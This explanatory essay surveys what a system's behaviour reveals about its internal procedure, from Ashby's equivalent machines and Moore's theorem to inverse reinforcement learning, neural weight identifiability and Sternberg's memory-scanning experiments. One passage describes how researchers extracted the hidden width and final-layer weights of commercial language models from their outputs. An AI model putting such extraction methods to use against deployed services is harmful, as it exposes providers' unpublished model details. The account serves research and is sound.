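The outputs will never diverge, because p and q are combinations of the contents of the two stores, with p = A + B and q = 0.5A + 0.2B. Solving for A and B gives A = (q − 0.2p)/0.3 and B = (0.5p − q)/0.3, so every state of one system corresponds to exactly one state of the other. Extra inputs don't make the outputs diverge either. If an experimenter can add 1 to each store, the same action in the other system adds 2 to p and 0.7 to q.

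Any other reversible mixture of A and B would give another system with the same outputs, so there are infinitely many such systems. Ashby's book contains a simple pair of this kind. In one, the new x is x + y and the new y is x − y. In the other, the new u is −u − v and the new v is −u + v. Replacing u with y and v with −x turns the second into the first.

Neither the separate stores nor the coupled pair has an unnecessary part. A single store that kept a constant fraction of its contents could not produce this series, because the output falls to 35% of its previous value at the first step and to about 41% at the second. If a psychologist recorded the series as the fading of a memory, both systems would give the same forgetting curve but suggest different things about the memory. The separate stores would be a slow part and a fast part that don't affect each other, so an injury might destroy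 one and leave the other working normally. In the coupled pair, each quantity's next value depends on the other quantity.

### Stored answers

A procedure need not calculate anything. The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that a machine could hold a conversation by looking up its replies. A conversation of limited length has finitely many possible opening sentences and finitely many sensible replies at each step, so programmers could in principle store them all in advance. The machine would find the conversation so far in its memory and give the reply stored with it. Block held that such a machine would not be intelligent, even though it could pass as a person in any conversation of that length. He concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, but he did not claim that there is only one right way to produce it. Shannon and the computer scientist John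 McCarthy had described a similar lookup table in 1956.

A table of responses can also reproduce the behaviour of any box with a finite number of inputs, if the trial has a fixed length. For the lamp box, a table for the first thousand presses needs a thousand and one entries. For a player in one of the 300-round rock-paper-scissors games that Wang and colleagues studied, a table would need a reply to every possible series of the opponent's moves, or about 10^143 entries. An investigator can reject that table because nobody could build it, but this reason comes from knowledge about what people can build and brains can hold, not from the record of moves. For smaller tasks, a table is an ordinary hypothesis. Someone who answers "56" when asked for seven times eight may have worked it out or learned it by heart.

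Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, point out that a lookup table and a recurrent neural system can give the same outputs while "differing radically in internal organisation". In their companion paper, Kanai and Ma apply the point to their own earlier theory, which defined a system's functional states entirely by its future responses to inputs. If a table contains the response to every possible history, it reduces to the same minimal machine as the system it copies, so the theory has to count the two as equivalent. They think that is unacceptable in a theory of consciousness. Their revised version also takes account of how a system responds when someone changes its internal parts, which an observer of a black box cannot do. (Neural networks that behave identically can also differ inside, as a later section describes.)

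### No record is long enough

In practice, nobody can try every series of inputs. Edward Moore proved in his 1956 work on finite-state machines that no finite experiment can completely identify an unknown machine. Whatever inputs an experimenter has tried, some other machine would have given the same outputs so far but would give different ones if the experiment continued.

Such a machine is easy to make for the lamp box. Suppose the lamp follows the rule about multiples of three for the first 1,000 presses and then stays off for good. An experimenter who presses the button 1,000 times will get the same record from this box as from the ordinary one. The two boxes first differ at press 1,002, when only the ordinary lamp comes on. An experimenter who continues to 2,000 presses will see the difference, but still cannot rule out a box that changes its rule after press 2,000.

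For any finite experiment on any machine, someone who wants to deceive the experimenter can add a counter that has no effect until it has counted past the length of the experiment. Resetting the machine or testing several identical ones does not help, because the counter can be set to outlast the longest run. Real devices sometimes contain such a counter for innocent reasons. A five-digit mechanical mileage counter adds one every mile for 99,999 miles and then returns to zero.

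The deceptive lamp box needs at least 1,001 states, one for each total from 0 to 999 and another in which the lamp is permanently off. Someone who knew that the box in front of them had no more than a hundred states could therefore rule out the deceptive design. Moore's theorem is about an experimenter who knows no such limit, and the next section covers what becomes possible when the limit is known.

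When a system's behaviour varies by chance, even hypotheses that make different predictions about the very next input can be hard to tell apart. Suppose one model predicts that an animal will choose the left-hand option with probability 0.50, and another predicts 0.51. After 100 choices, the observed proportion will typically be about five percentage points away from the true probability, so the data hardly help to distinguish the models. After 10,000 choices, the typical error is half a percentage point and the difference between the models is just becoming detectable, but by then a real animal may have learned something and changed its procedure.

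### When nobody can find the rule in time

Some black boxes would remain unexplained even if only one procedure fit their observed behaviour. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the objection that people cannot be machines because no set of rules describes everything they do. He replied that people might follow laws that nobody has been able to discover. If such laws were always easy to find, he argued, a thousand years should be enough for someone to learn to predict a simple computer by watching it.

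Turing doubted that observing a machine would always reveal enough to predict its behaviour, and he gave an example. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict the reply to an untried number.

Trying all 9 × 10^15 sixteen-figure numbers at two seconds each would take more than 500 million years. In Turing's thousand years, an investigator could collect about 16 billion replies, fewer than two for every million possible inputs. An investigator who instead checked which programs of 1,000 storage units fit the replies would have 2^1000, or about 10^301, possibilities to go through, even if each unit held only one binary digit.

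Turing offered his example as a challenge and did not prove that there was no clever shortcut. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant considered a learner who receives randomly drawn inputs with the correct outputs and must find a rule that usually predicts further outputs correctly. The time this takes must not grow too fast as the problem gets larger. They proved that a learner who could always do this for some simple systems, either small formulae made of "and", "or" and "not" or finite automata, could also break well-known codes, which would be very surprising.

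The codes are public-key systems, in which anyone can use a published key to encode a message, but only the owner of a secret key can decode it. An attacker can make up a million messages and encode them all, which gives a million examples of what the owner's decoder does, each with a coded message as the input and the original as the output. If some method could learn to predict the decoder from these examples, the attacker could use it to read messages that other people had sent. The decoder is quite a short procedure, and an attacker may know everything about it except one secret number. Decoding would still be too much work for a small formula, so the examples in the proof also contain some intermediate results, which anyone can calculate without the secret key.

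Because correct predictions are enough to break the code, it doesn't matter whether the learner's hypothesis is a formula, an automaton or an enormous neural network. This goes further than the previous section's result that finding the *smallest* machine to fit a record is NP-complete. That result left open the possibility that a larger model would be easy to find and would predict just as well. The task would be hard even for a learner that only had to do slightly better than guessing.

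The proof depends on the codes being secure, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It applies to learners that are given their examples, so it does not contradict Angluin's result about a learner that chooses its own inputs and has a teacher.

There is no particular reason to think that a rat's brain conceals its procedure the way a code does, and Ji-An and colleagues predicted rats' choices fairly well with networks of two units. If the codes are secure, Kearns and Valiant's result rules out a general method that would work quickly from examples on every box with a simple procedure inside.

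### Choosing the simplest procedure

Hardly anyone who had pressed the button 1,000 times would believe that the lamp was about to stay off for ever. The ordinary rule needs three states and the deceptive one needs 1,001, and most people would choose the simpler rule. This preference, known as Occam's razor, is a sensible answer to Moore's theorem if the aim is to predict what the lamp will do at the next press.

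Choosing the machine with the fewest states is less helpful if the aim is to find out what is inside. Someone who always did this would wrongly conclude that the box with the six-place wheel had a three-place wheel. The rule cannot be used to choose between the two stores and the coupled pair, because each system has two quantities and its description needs two starting values and two other numbers (0.5 and 0.2 for the stores, −0.1 and 0.7 for the pair).

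How simple a procedure is also depends on the language used to describe it. In a programming language with built-in arithmetic, the lamp box can be described briefly as adding one to the count and lighting the lamp if the count is divisible by three. In a language whose basic operations are turning wheels and closing contacts, the three-place wheel has a very short description, while a device for long division would take pages. Knowing the box's basic operations would show which language to use, but those operations are its architecture, which an observer of a black box cannot see.

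The most general measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. It too depends on the programming language. Switching languages can change every length by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. For very long descriptions, this constant is small in comparison. For two short procedures, though, it may be much larger than the difference in their lengths, and there is no limit to how large it can be if the languages are different enough.

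Researchers face the same difficulty when they compare real models. For example, whether the small networks of Ji-An and colleagues were as simple as the handmade models depends on whether one counts internal variables or adjustable parameters.

### Separating goals from ways of planning

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that simplicity can fail even if the observer knows everything about the behaviour and has chosen a sensible language. The paper concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to work out what people want by watching what they do. This is difficult because people often fail to do what would get them what they want.

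Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives a value to each action in each situation and represents the person's goals. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation. All of the person's skill, bias and foolishness is in p. A pair fits the behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the person's actual policy. They assume that the observer already knows π completely, so further observation would add nothing.

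One of their examples is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, and whoever has the better hand takes the money. She may want the money and expect to win because of the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect him to win because of his confidence. The two goals are exact opposites in this situation, but calling is the rational choice for both.

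An observer could learn more by watching Alice play when she knows what Bob has. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work in practice, but they argue that we would be relying on assumptions about how people pursue their goals. Without any assumptions, every reward function fits every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the policy anyway. They then ask whether a preference for simple pairs would exclude such planners, and show that it would not. Three absurd pairs fit any policy:

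- **The indifferent pair.** The planner produces π whatever the reward is, and the reward is zero for everything. On this account Alice has no goals.
- **The greedy pair.** The planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever Alice actually does and 0 for anything else. On this account she is perfectly rational and everything she does is exactly what she wanted.
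- **The anti-greedy pair.** The planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever Alice actually does and 0 for anything else. On this account she is as irrational as anyone could be.

All three pairs are about as simple as possible, with descriptions at most a small constant longer than the shortest for any pair that fits the behaviour. Applying p to R gives π, so a description of any fitting pair also describes π and cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of π. Adding a few lines of code to a description of π turns it into any of the three pairs.

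They also consider a pair that does seem reasonable, one that gives Alice ordinary human goals and ordinary human failings. For any planner p, they define −p as the planner that does with a reward R what p would do with −R. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

so the pair (−p, −R) fits her behaviour just as well, and the only addition to its description is two minus signs. In this version Alice has precisely the opposite goals and pursues them so badly that she does everything she would have done anyway. Simplicity cannot decide between this and the reasonable account.

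These results hold for any language in which a short program can perform steps such as reversing a sign or searching for the highest reward. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a language that writes the correct pair as "0" and makes all the others very long. But the inventor would have to know which pair was correct.

They also conjecture that the reasonable pair is more complex than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. They support this with informal arguments. For example, a reasonable pair has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is, and people from different cultures disagree about what counts as rational. This conjecture is the least secure part of the paper, but the argument about minus signs does not need it, because a preference for simplicity cannot identify what the person wants if a set of goals and its exact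 opposite are equally simple.

Other measures of simplicity do no better, according to Armstrong and Mindermann. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the indifferent pair, because that pair takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function also leaves the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere, and limiting only the complexity of the planner leaves the other two pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest could still meet the requirement.

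Physicists can discover laws even though their explanations face a similar problem. They explain what they observe by combining laws with starting conditions. Someone could replace both with a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens, and by similar reasoning its shortest description would be about as short as that of the best physical theory. But a physicist can change the starting conditions, for example by releasing a pendulum from a new angle, and see whether the same law still holds. It is much harder to give a person new goals while keeping their way of planning the same, and nobody could confirm from behaviour alone that this had happened.

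Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless, because people judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree. They argue that observation and simplicity cannot explain this agreement, so people must also share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and suggest building a minimal set of them into the machine. A common one is that people choose better actions more often than worse ones and that their mistakes are random. This assumption fails when people repeat the same mistake, because the machine then treats the mistake as a preference. Rust made the stronger assumption that Harold Zurcher replaced bus engines at the best possible times given his costs. If Zurcher was overcautious, the model would fit his decisions by assigning him costs he did not have.

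## When can behaviour fix what is inside?

Any inference from a box's behaviour to its inside needs an assumption, as Rust's inference from Harold Zurcher's decisions to his costs did. A feature of a system is identifiable if, under stated assumptions, ideal data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Identifiability is therefore always conditional on the box belonging to a certain class of systems.

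Ashby's heavy wheel on a spring is a simple case. If the engineer knows that the box obeys the same form of equation as the wheel, its responses to sufficiently varied inputs fix the equation's three numbers, but not whether the parts are mechanical or electrical. Behaviour also cannot reveal any change that doesn't affect the outputs, such as numbering the parts in a different order. Mathematicians call such changes symmetries, and say that the behaviour fixes the system "up to" them.

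### A limit on the number of states

The machines behind Moore's theorem, which match another machine's behaviour at first and later diverge, need extra states to count the steps before they diverge. If the experimenter knows that the box has at most m states, a finite number of tests can determine how it behaves.

M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, independently worked out how to choose the tests. Suppose the experimenter has a model with n states, none of them superfluous. Each of Chow's tests has three parts:

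- a series of inputs that takes the model to one of its states, chosen so that the tests together cover every transition;
- any series of up to m − n further inputs, in case the box has states that the model lacks;
- a series that helps to tell the model's states apart.

Chow proved that if the box gives the predicted outputs in all these tests, it will behave like the model for every series of inputs, however long. He assumed that the box is a finite-state machine with the same inputs as the model, and that it always starts in the same state.

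Suppose the experimenter has the three-state model of the lamp box and knows that the real box has no more than a hundred states. Three presses take the model through every state and back to the start, up to 97 more allow for unknown states, and one last press is enough to tell any two of the model's states apart. The longest test is therefore 101 presses, and because there is only one button, a single run of that length includes all the shorter tests. If the lamp follows the rule about multiples of three throughout that run, it will always follow it.

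The reason is that a box with a hundred states must be in the same state at two of the 101 moments from the start to the hundredth press, and from then on it can only repeat the same loop. If the length of the loop is a multiple of three, the pattern will last forever. If not, the lamp will break the pattern by press 101 at the latest. A hundred presses would not be enough, because the box could return at the hundredth press to the state it was in after the 98th. The lamp is off at both points, so the error would only show at the next press, when the lamp would come on one press early.

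The 101 presses are enough to predict everything the lamp will do, but not to tell what kind of wheel is inside. A wheel with three, six or 99 places would pass, for the reasons in the previous section.

The limit is hard to know, and Chow wrote that "human judgment must be used in estimating the maximum number of states". He was checking software designs against what the designers wanted, and in his own trials he assumed that the correct design had as many states as the one he was testing. For one module of a process-control system, with five states and four inputs, this assumption gave 48 short tests. They exposed an error that testing every pair of successive transitions could have missed.

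*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) explains that if the box has no more states than the model, the number of tests grows only polynomially with the size of the model. But the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of extra states, as it did for Angluin's learner. In *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, Vaandrager and Melse (2024) object that there is usually no sensible way to keep the number of extra states small for a black box, because one more yes-or-no variable in a program can double its states. They mention a learned model, with 55 states and 13 inputs, of part of the FreeBSD operating system. To allow for one such variable, the middle part of Chow's tests would have to include every sequence of 55 inputs, about 10^61 in all.

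Vaandrager and Melse propose assuming instead that every state of the box lies within a few inputs of a state the experimenter already knows how to reach. If "a few" means two, the assumption allows for FreeBSD boxes with up to 9,309 states. They proved that two established methods of choosing tests, which their inventors had justified by a limit on the number of states, also work under the new assumption. Three other methods do not always work under it. The assumption would still exclude the lamp box that changes its rule after 1,000 presses, because its last state is very far from those the experimenter knows how to reach.

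### The weights of a neural network

A unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds them up together with a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. One common choice is max(0, z), which replaces negative totals with zero. Here are two networks, each with a single unit of this kind:

| Input x | 2·max(0, x − 1) | max(0, 2x − 2) |
|---|---|---|
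| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

The first network has an incoming weight of 1, a bias of −1 and an outgoing weight of 2. The second has 2, −2 and 1. Both give the same output for every x, as does any network we get by multiplying the incoming weight and the bias by the same positive number and dividing the outgoing weight by it. If we know that the box contains one unit of this type, we can learn from its behaviour that the graph bends at x = 1 and that the slope changes there from 0 to 2, but not what the three separate numbers are.

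The separate numbers would matter if someone changed the network. Raising the bias by 1 would move the bend to x = 0 in the first network, but only to x = 0.5 in the second.

Other units leave less freedom. In 1992, the mathematician Héctor Sussmann studied networks with one layer of units that use the function tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. If we multiply such a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number other than 1, its response changes shape, and no outgoing weight can undo that. But because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), we can reverse the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight without changing the network's output. Reordering the units also leaves the output unchanged. Sussmann proved that if the network has no superfluous units, its function fixes all the weights and biases up to these two kinds of change. A network with three units has 6 possible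 orders and 8 possible choices of sign, which gives 48 equivalent versions.

If a network has superfluous units, its behaviour leaves much more about its weights undetermined. For example, two tanh units with identical incoming weights and biases have the same combined effect whether their outgoing weights are 2 and 3, 1 and 4, or any other pair that adds up to 5.

In 1994, Charles Fefferman extended the result to networks with any number of layers. If the weights avoid certain coincidences, the function fixes the number of layers, the number of units in each and the weights, up to the same kinds of symmetry. Fefferman assumed that the investigator knows the function exactly, which no finite set of measurements can ensure. He and Sussmann proved that there is essentially one answer but, as Kearns and Valiant's result illustrates, this does not guarantee that anyone can find it in a reasonable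 time.

Later researchers recovered weights in practice from small networks with max(0, z) units. The graph of such a network is made of flat pieces, and the places where they meet give information about individual units, as the bend does in the one-unit case. David Rolnick and Konrad Kording used this to recover the weights and the arrangement of the units for some networks. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov recovered a network with about 100,000 weights from roughly three million queries. They knew its arrangement in advance and received its outputs to high precision. As in the one-unit case, they had no way to recover the scale of each unit's weights.

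In 2024, Carlini and colleagues reported a more limited result for commercial language models. The last step of such a model turns a list of numbers, whose length is the model's hidden width, into a score for every word or piece of a word that might come next. There are tens of thousands of scores but far fewer numbers in the list, so the scores can vary independently in only as many ways as the list has numbers. From the outputs of two older OpenAI models, the researchers found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the unpublished width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was then in wide use. For the older models they recovered the weights of the last step too, but only up to a reversible mixture of the numbers in the list. The same freedom made the two separate stores indistinguishable from the coupled pair.

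OpenAI and Google changed their services in response, so an investigator today would not have the access the researchers had in early 2024. The result gave no information about the earlier layers, where most of the model's computation happens.

In all these cases, the investigators knew that the box contained a network of a certain type. A lookup table or an ordinary program could give the same outputs to any precision they could measure, and the same calculation would then return network weights even though the box contained no network.

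### Does a good regulator need a model?

Some researchers have tried to learn about the inside of a system from how well it performs, without assuming what it is made of. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) considers regulators, systems that keep something steady despite disturbances. One example is a hunter who has to hit a pheasant whatever the wind and the bird's angle of flight.

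In their theorem, an event S in the outside system and a response R by the regulator together determine an outcome Z. They count regulation as successful if the entropy of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same. The theorem states that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible entropy gives one definite response to each event, so that R = h(S) for some rule h.

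To prove this, suppose a regulator responds to the same event in different ways that lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability from the less common outcome to the more common one would reduce the entropy, so the regulator is not optimal. All of an optimal regulator's responses to a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and using only one of them would work just as well.

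A device that heats a room in cold weather, cools it in hot weather and otherwise does nothing follows a rule of this kind. Conant and Ashby call the device a model of the weather because its actions correspond to the state of the weather through h. They applied the same reasoning to the brain, which regulates the conditions its owner needs to survive, and concluded that "there can no longer be question about whether the brain models its environment".

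The theorem does not support so strong a conclusion. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that it allows for successful regulators that are not models, which they describe as unnecessarily complex. For example, a device with two equally good ways of cooling the room might choose between them at random. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem therefore falls short of the claim about *every* good regulator in Conant and Ashby's title, as John Baez and John Wentworth had pointed out in blog posts.

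A more serious objection is that h can be the same for every event, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) observe in *General agents contain world models*. If a room is so well insulated that it stays at the same temperature when left alone, a device that never does anything is an optimal regulator and would therefore count as a model of the weather. A heater that kept the room at exactly 45 °C would also count as successful, because low entropy does not require a good outcome. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem depends on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

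Even a complicated h is only a rule for turning inputs into outputs, so Conant and Ashby's theorem narrows down what an ideal regulator does but gives little information about how it does it.

Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement theorem that covers every good regulator, using a different meaning of "model". They treat the regulator and its environment as two connected machines. Regulation works if there is a set of combined states, all acceptable, that the pair never leaves once it enters. An observer can then assign to each regulator state x the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with x in this set.

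For example, suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C and runs its heater only below 22 °C. An observer can interpret "heater on" as the belief that the room is between 19 and 22 °C. As the thermostat switches on and off, these supposed beliefs change consistently with what happens in the room. Virgo and colleagues show that a system regulates successfully exactly when such an interpretation exists.

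They say that the observer supplies part of the model. The observer has to decide which object is the regulator, what it is supposed to achieve and which set of states to use, and a different observer could assign different beliefs. Their theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state, so its single "belief" about the door never changes. They don't recommend taking that belief seriously. A detective's beliefs would change in a complicated way as the detective gradually ruled out suspects, and would reflect what the detective knew. The theorem covers both cases, so competence at one task is not enough to tell them apart.

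### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion by considering an agent that is competent at many tasks. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. For each state s and action a, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P. They define a world model as an estimate of all these probabilities.

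An investigator can give the agent goals with up to n steps to complete in order. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Under these assumptions, the agent's choices reveal the probabilities.

Suppose a robot's push opens a stuck door 30% of the time, but an investigator doesn't know this figure. The investigator sets the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways: in 100 attempts, the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The robot's choice of action shows which one it is going for. If r is 10, a competent robot will go for "more than 10", and if r is 50, it will go for "at most 50". As the investigator raises r from 0, an ideal robot will switch from "more than" to "at most" when r reaches 30, the median number of openings. The investigator can then infer, without ever watching the door, that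 a push opens it about 30% of the time. Setting similar goals for every state and action gives the whole world model.

An imperfect robot may switch in slightly the wrong place. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate of P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.3 and an agent half as likely to succeed as the best possible agent, the error is at most about 0.09 if n is 101, and 0.009 if n is 10,001. So the error can be small even for an agent that often fails, if the agent can handle long enough goals.

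The researchers also tested a simplified version of the method on agents they had trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the assumption about competence. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

But Richens and colleagues proved that when an agent cares only about the result of its next action, even its best possible choices give no information about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends their main result to agents that cannot see the whole state of the environment, and to some less general agents.

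These results do not conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour cannot reveal a person's goals. At the poker table, both Alice's goals and her skill in pursuing them were unknown. Here the investigator chooses the goal and assumes the agent is good at achieving it. An agent that systematically pursued the opposite of every goal it was given would give misleading answers, but the assumption rules it out because it would fail at those goals.

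### Does the agent use the extracted model?

The robot does not need to contain the number 0.3. For this one door, it could store a list of 100 answers, with "more than" for each r from 0 to 29 and "at most" for each r from 30 to 99. The investigator would extract the same probability from the list. Similarly, someone can work out the length of the lunar month from a printed tide table, because the highest tides come at about the new and full moon. The table contains that information, but nobody uses the length of the month when looking up a tide.

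Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They claim that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. The encoding is still a substantial result. Their extraction method is the same for every agent and environment that meets the assumptions, and it takes only the agent's choices as input, so the investigator cannot be supplying the probabilities by accident.

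They also describe a variation in which the agent may be wrong about the world. If it pursues its goals competently according to its own model, the same calculation recovers that model, including its mistakes. But this version assumes that the agent has a model and behaves consistently with it, so it cannot be evidence that the agent uses one.

The case for use gets stronger as the range of goals grows. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 100 state-action pairs, and so 10^20 possible goals that consist of reaching ten of these pairs in order. An agent that did well on all of them could hardly store a separate answer for each, and would have to work out many answers from something more compact. Like the argument against a giant lookup table for rock-paper-scissors, this argument relies on knowing how much an agent can store. It also doesn't show that the compact thing is a list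 of probabilities for single actions, since the agent might instead remember how often whole routes succeed.

An investigator could get more evidence by changing the environment. Suppose someone oils the door so that it opens 60% of the time, and the robot finds this out by pushing it. If the robot then changes its choices for many goals that involve the door, including goals it has not attempted since the door was oiled, it probably consults a shared record of how the door behaves for all of them. A robot that stored a separate answer for each goal would have to relearn those answers one at a time.

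## Can timing and errors separate procedures that give the same answers?

A robot that looks up its actions in a list and a robot that works them out may always choose the same actions, but they will probably take different amounts of time. Psychologists can rarely observe directly the procedure a person uses, so they rely heavily on differences like this.

A person who works out seven times eight by adding up eights should take longer than they would for two times eight, because there are more eights to add. For a person who remembers the answer, the size of the numbers should matter less than how often they have practised that line of the table. The two people should also make different mistakes. If the person who adds loses count of the eights, they will get something like 48 or 64. The person who remembers might say 54, which is the answer to six times nine and is not a multiple of eight.

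Response times and errors are still outputs. In Ashby's terms, a psychologist who starts to record them has added variables and is studying a new box. Fewer procedures will fit the longer record, but more than one still can. For example, an engineer could build a machine that looks up every product and then waits a little longer before giving larger products.

### Pylyshyn's case for response times

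The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued, most fully in his 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*, that a psychological model should be strongly equivalent to the person it describes, which means that it should reach the same answers by the same steps. He therefore wanted evidence about the steps, and response times were one of his main sources.

Absolute times are of little use, because a computer may take a microsecond to do what takes a person a second. Pylyshyn instead compared how the times vary across problems. A program that multiplies by adding up eights needs six additions for seven times eight and one for two times eight. If people take no longer over seven times eight than over two times eight, the program is at best weakly equivalent to them.

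This comparison works only if the program's steps correspond to the person's basic operations. A programmer could define a single operation that adds up any number of eights at once, and the same program would then solve every problem in one step. So Pylyshyn also needed a way to tell which operations belong to the mind's architecture.

His test was whether a process is cognitively penetrable, meaning that it changes in a way that makes sense given what the person believes or wants. Someone who learns that a street is closed will walk home another way, so the process of choosing a route is penetrable. The architecture should not change in this way.

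He illustrated the danger of ignoring this with a black box that sends English words in Morse code, as short and long pulses. Whenever a single short pulse and a pair of short pulses occur next to each other, the pair comes first, unless a certain pattern of four pulses precedes them, in which case the order is reversed. This regularity is the spelling rule "i before e, except after c", but an observer who didn't know the pulses were Morse code might look for a circuit that produces it. If the box sent French instead, the regularity would disappear, although the box's construction would be the same.

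Pylyshyn thought psychologists had made this mistake about mental images. In 1978, Stephen Kosslyn and two colleagues had people memorise a map of an imaginary island, picture it, and scan in their minds from one landmark to another. The farther apart the landmarks were, the longer people took. Kosslyn concluded that people scan something that has distances in it, as a picture does. Pylyshyn replied that people know real scanning takes longer over greater distances, and may take the appropriate time when asked to imagine it. In his own version, people pictured the map but gave the direction from one landmark to another instead of scanning, and distance no longer affected their times.

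His objection does not cover every result of this kind. Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker showed people dots, removed them, and asked whether an arrow pointed to where one of the dots had been. They never mentioned scanning or images, but people still took longer when the dot was farther from the arrow.

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, consider Pylyshyn's standard too demanding for comparing a brain with a computer, since the two are unlikely to share basic operations. They rename it "hard equivalence" and use "strong equivalence" for a looser similarity, such as both systems making attempts, failing and revising.

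### Sternberg's memory-scanning experiment

The best-known example of inferring a procedure from response times is Sternberg's (1966) *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*. On each trial, a student saw a series of one to six different digits, each for 1.2 seconds. Two seconds after the series ended, there was a warning signal and then a test digit. The student pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the series and another if it had not. The task was easy. After some practice, eight students did 144 trials each, and they pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3% of them.

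The average time rose in an almost perfectly straight line, by 37.9 milliseconds for each extra digit in memory. The line gives 435 ms for one digit and 625 ms for six, and extending it back to zero digits gives 397.2 ms. Sternberg took the 397.2 ms to be the time for everything that does not depend on the length of the series, such as seeing the test digit and moving the hand, and the 37.9 ms to be the time for comparing the test digit with one digit in memory. On this account, people compare the digits one at a time, at 25 to 30 per second.

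Sternberg also concluded from the "yes" and "no" answers that the search is exhaustive, meaning that people go through the whole series even after they have found a match. To answer "no" about a series of s digits, a person has to make all s comparisons. Someone who stopped at the first match would need only (s + 1)/2 comparisons on average to answer "yes", or 3.5 for six digits, so response time should rise half as steeply with s for "yes" as for "no". For series of two to six digits, the two slopes were almost the same. The exception was a single digit, for which "yes" was about 50 ms faster than "no".

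Sternberg suggested that if checking for a match is slow and interrupts the comparisons, it may be quicker to make all the comparisons and check once at the end. Corbin and Marquer (2008), in *Effect of a simple experimental control*, describe a similar mechanism, in which the memory marks a place for each digit in the series and a comparator goes through all the marked places. They also report that Sternberg later put the usual slope between 35 and 45 ms.

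In a second experiment, six students used the same set of one, two or four digits for many trials, and the slope was 38.3 ms per digit. Students had used a set 120 times on average before any given answer, so practice had apparently not made the search faster. Pylyshyn's worry about knowledge has little force here, because people know that longer journeys take longer, but hardly anyone would know to add 38 ms for each digit.

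Sternberg also considered whether people compare all the digits at once, in parallel. If all the comparisons started and ended together, extra digits would add no time, but his results showed that they did. If the comparisons started together but took varying times, the person would have to wait for the slowest, which would tend to take longer in a longer series. Sternberg used a mathematical limit on how quickly this wait can grow if the comparisons don't affect one another, and the students' times grew faster than that limit.

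### Townsend's counterexample

That proviso left out a large class of parallel procedures. If a person divides a fixed capacity for making comparisons among the digits, each comparison will be slower when there are more digits. In *A note on the identifiability of parallel and serial processes* (1971), the mathematical psychologist James Townsend worked out when systems of this general kind can be told apart. The simplest case needs only two items.

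Suppose the time a comparison takes is exponentially distributed with rate v. Then the chance that it is still running after time t is e^(−vt), its average duration is 1/v, and its chance of finishing in the next instant is the same however long it has been running.

A serial system picks one of the two items at random and compares it at rate v, then compares the other at the same rate. Each comparison takes 1/v on average, so the mean finishing time is 1/v for the first and 2/v for the second.

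A parallel system starts on both items at once and gives each of them half the capacity, so each runs at rate v/2. The chance that neither has finished by time t is

e^(−vt/2) × e^(−vt/2) = e^(−vt),

which is exactly the chance that the serial system's first comparison is still running. The first to finish does so after 1/v on average, and it is equally likely to be either item. The system now gives the whole rate v to the survivor. Because a comparison's chance of finishing doesn't depend on how long it has been running, the survivor will take a further 1/v on average, as if it had only just started. Both are complete after 2/v.

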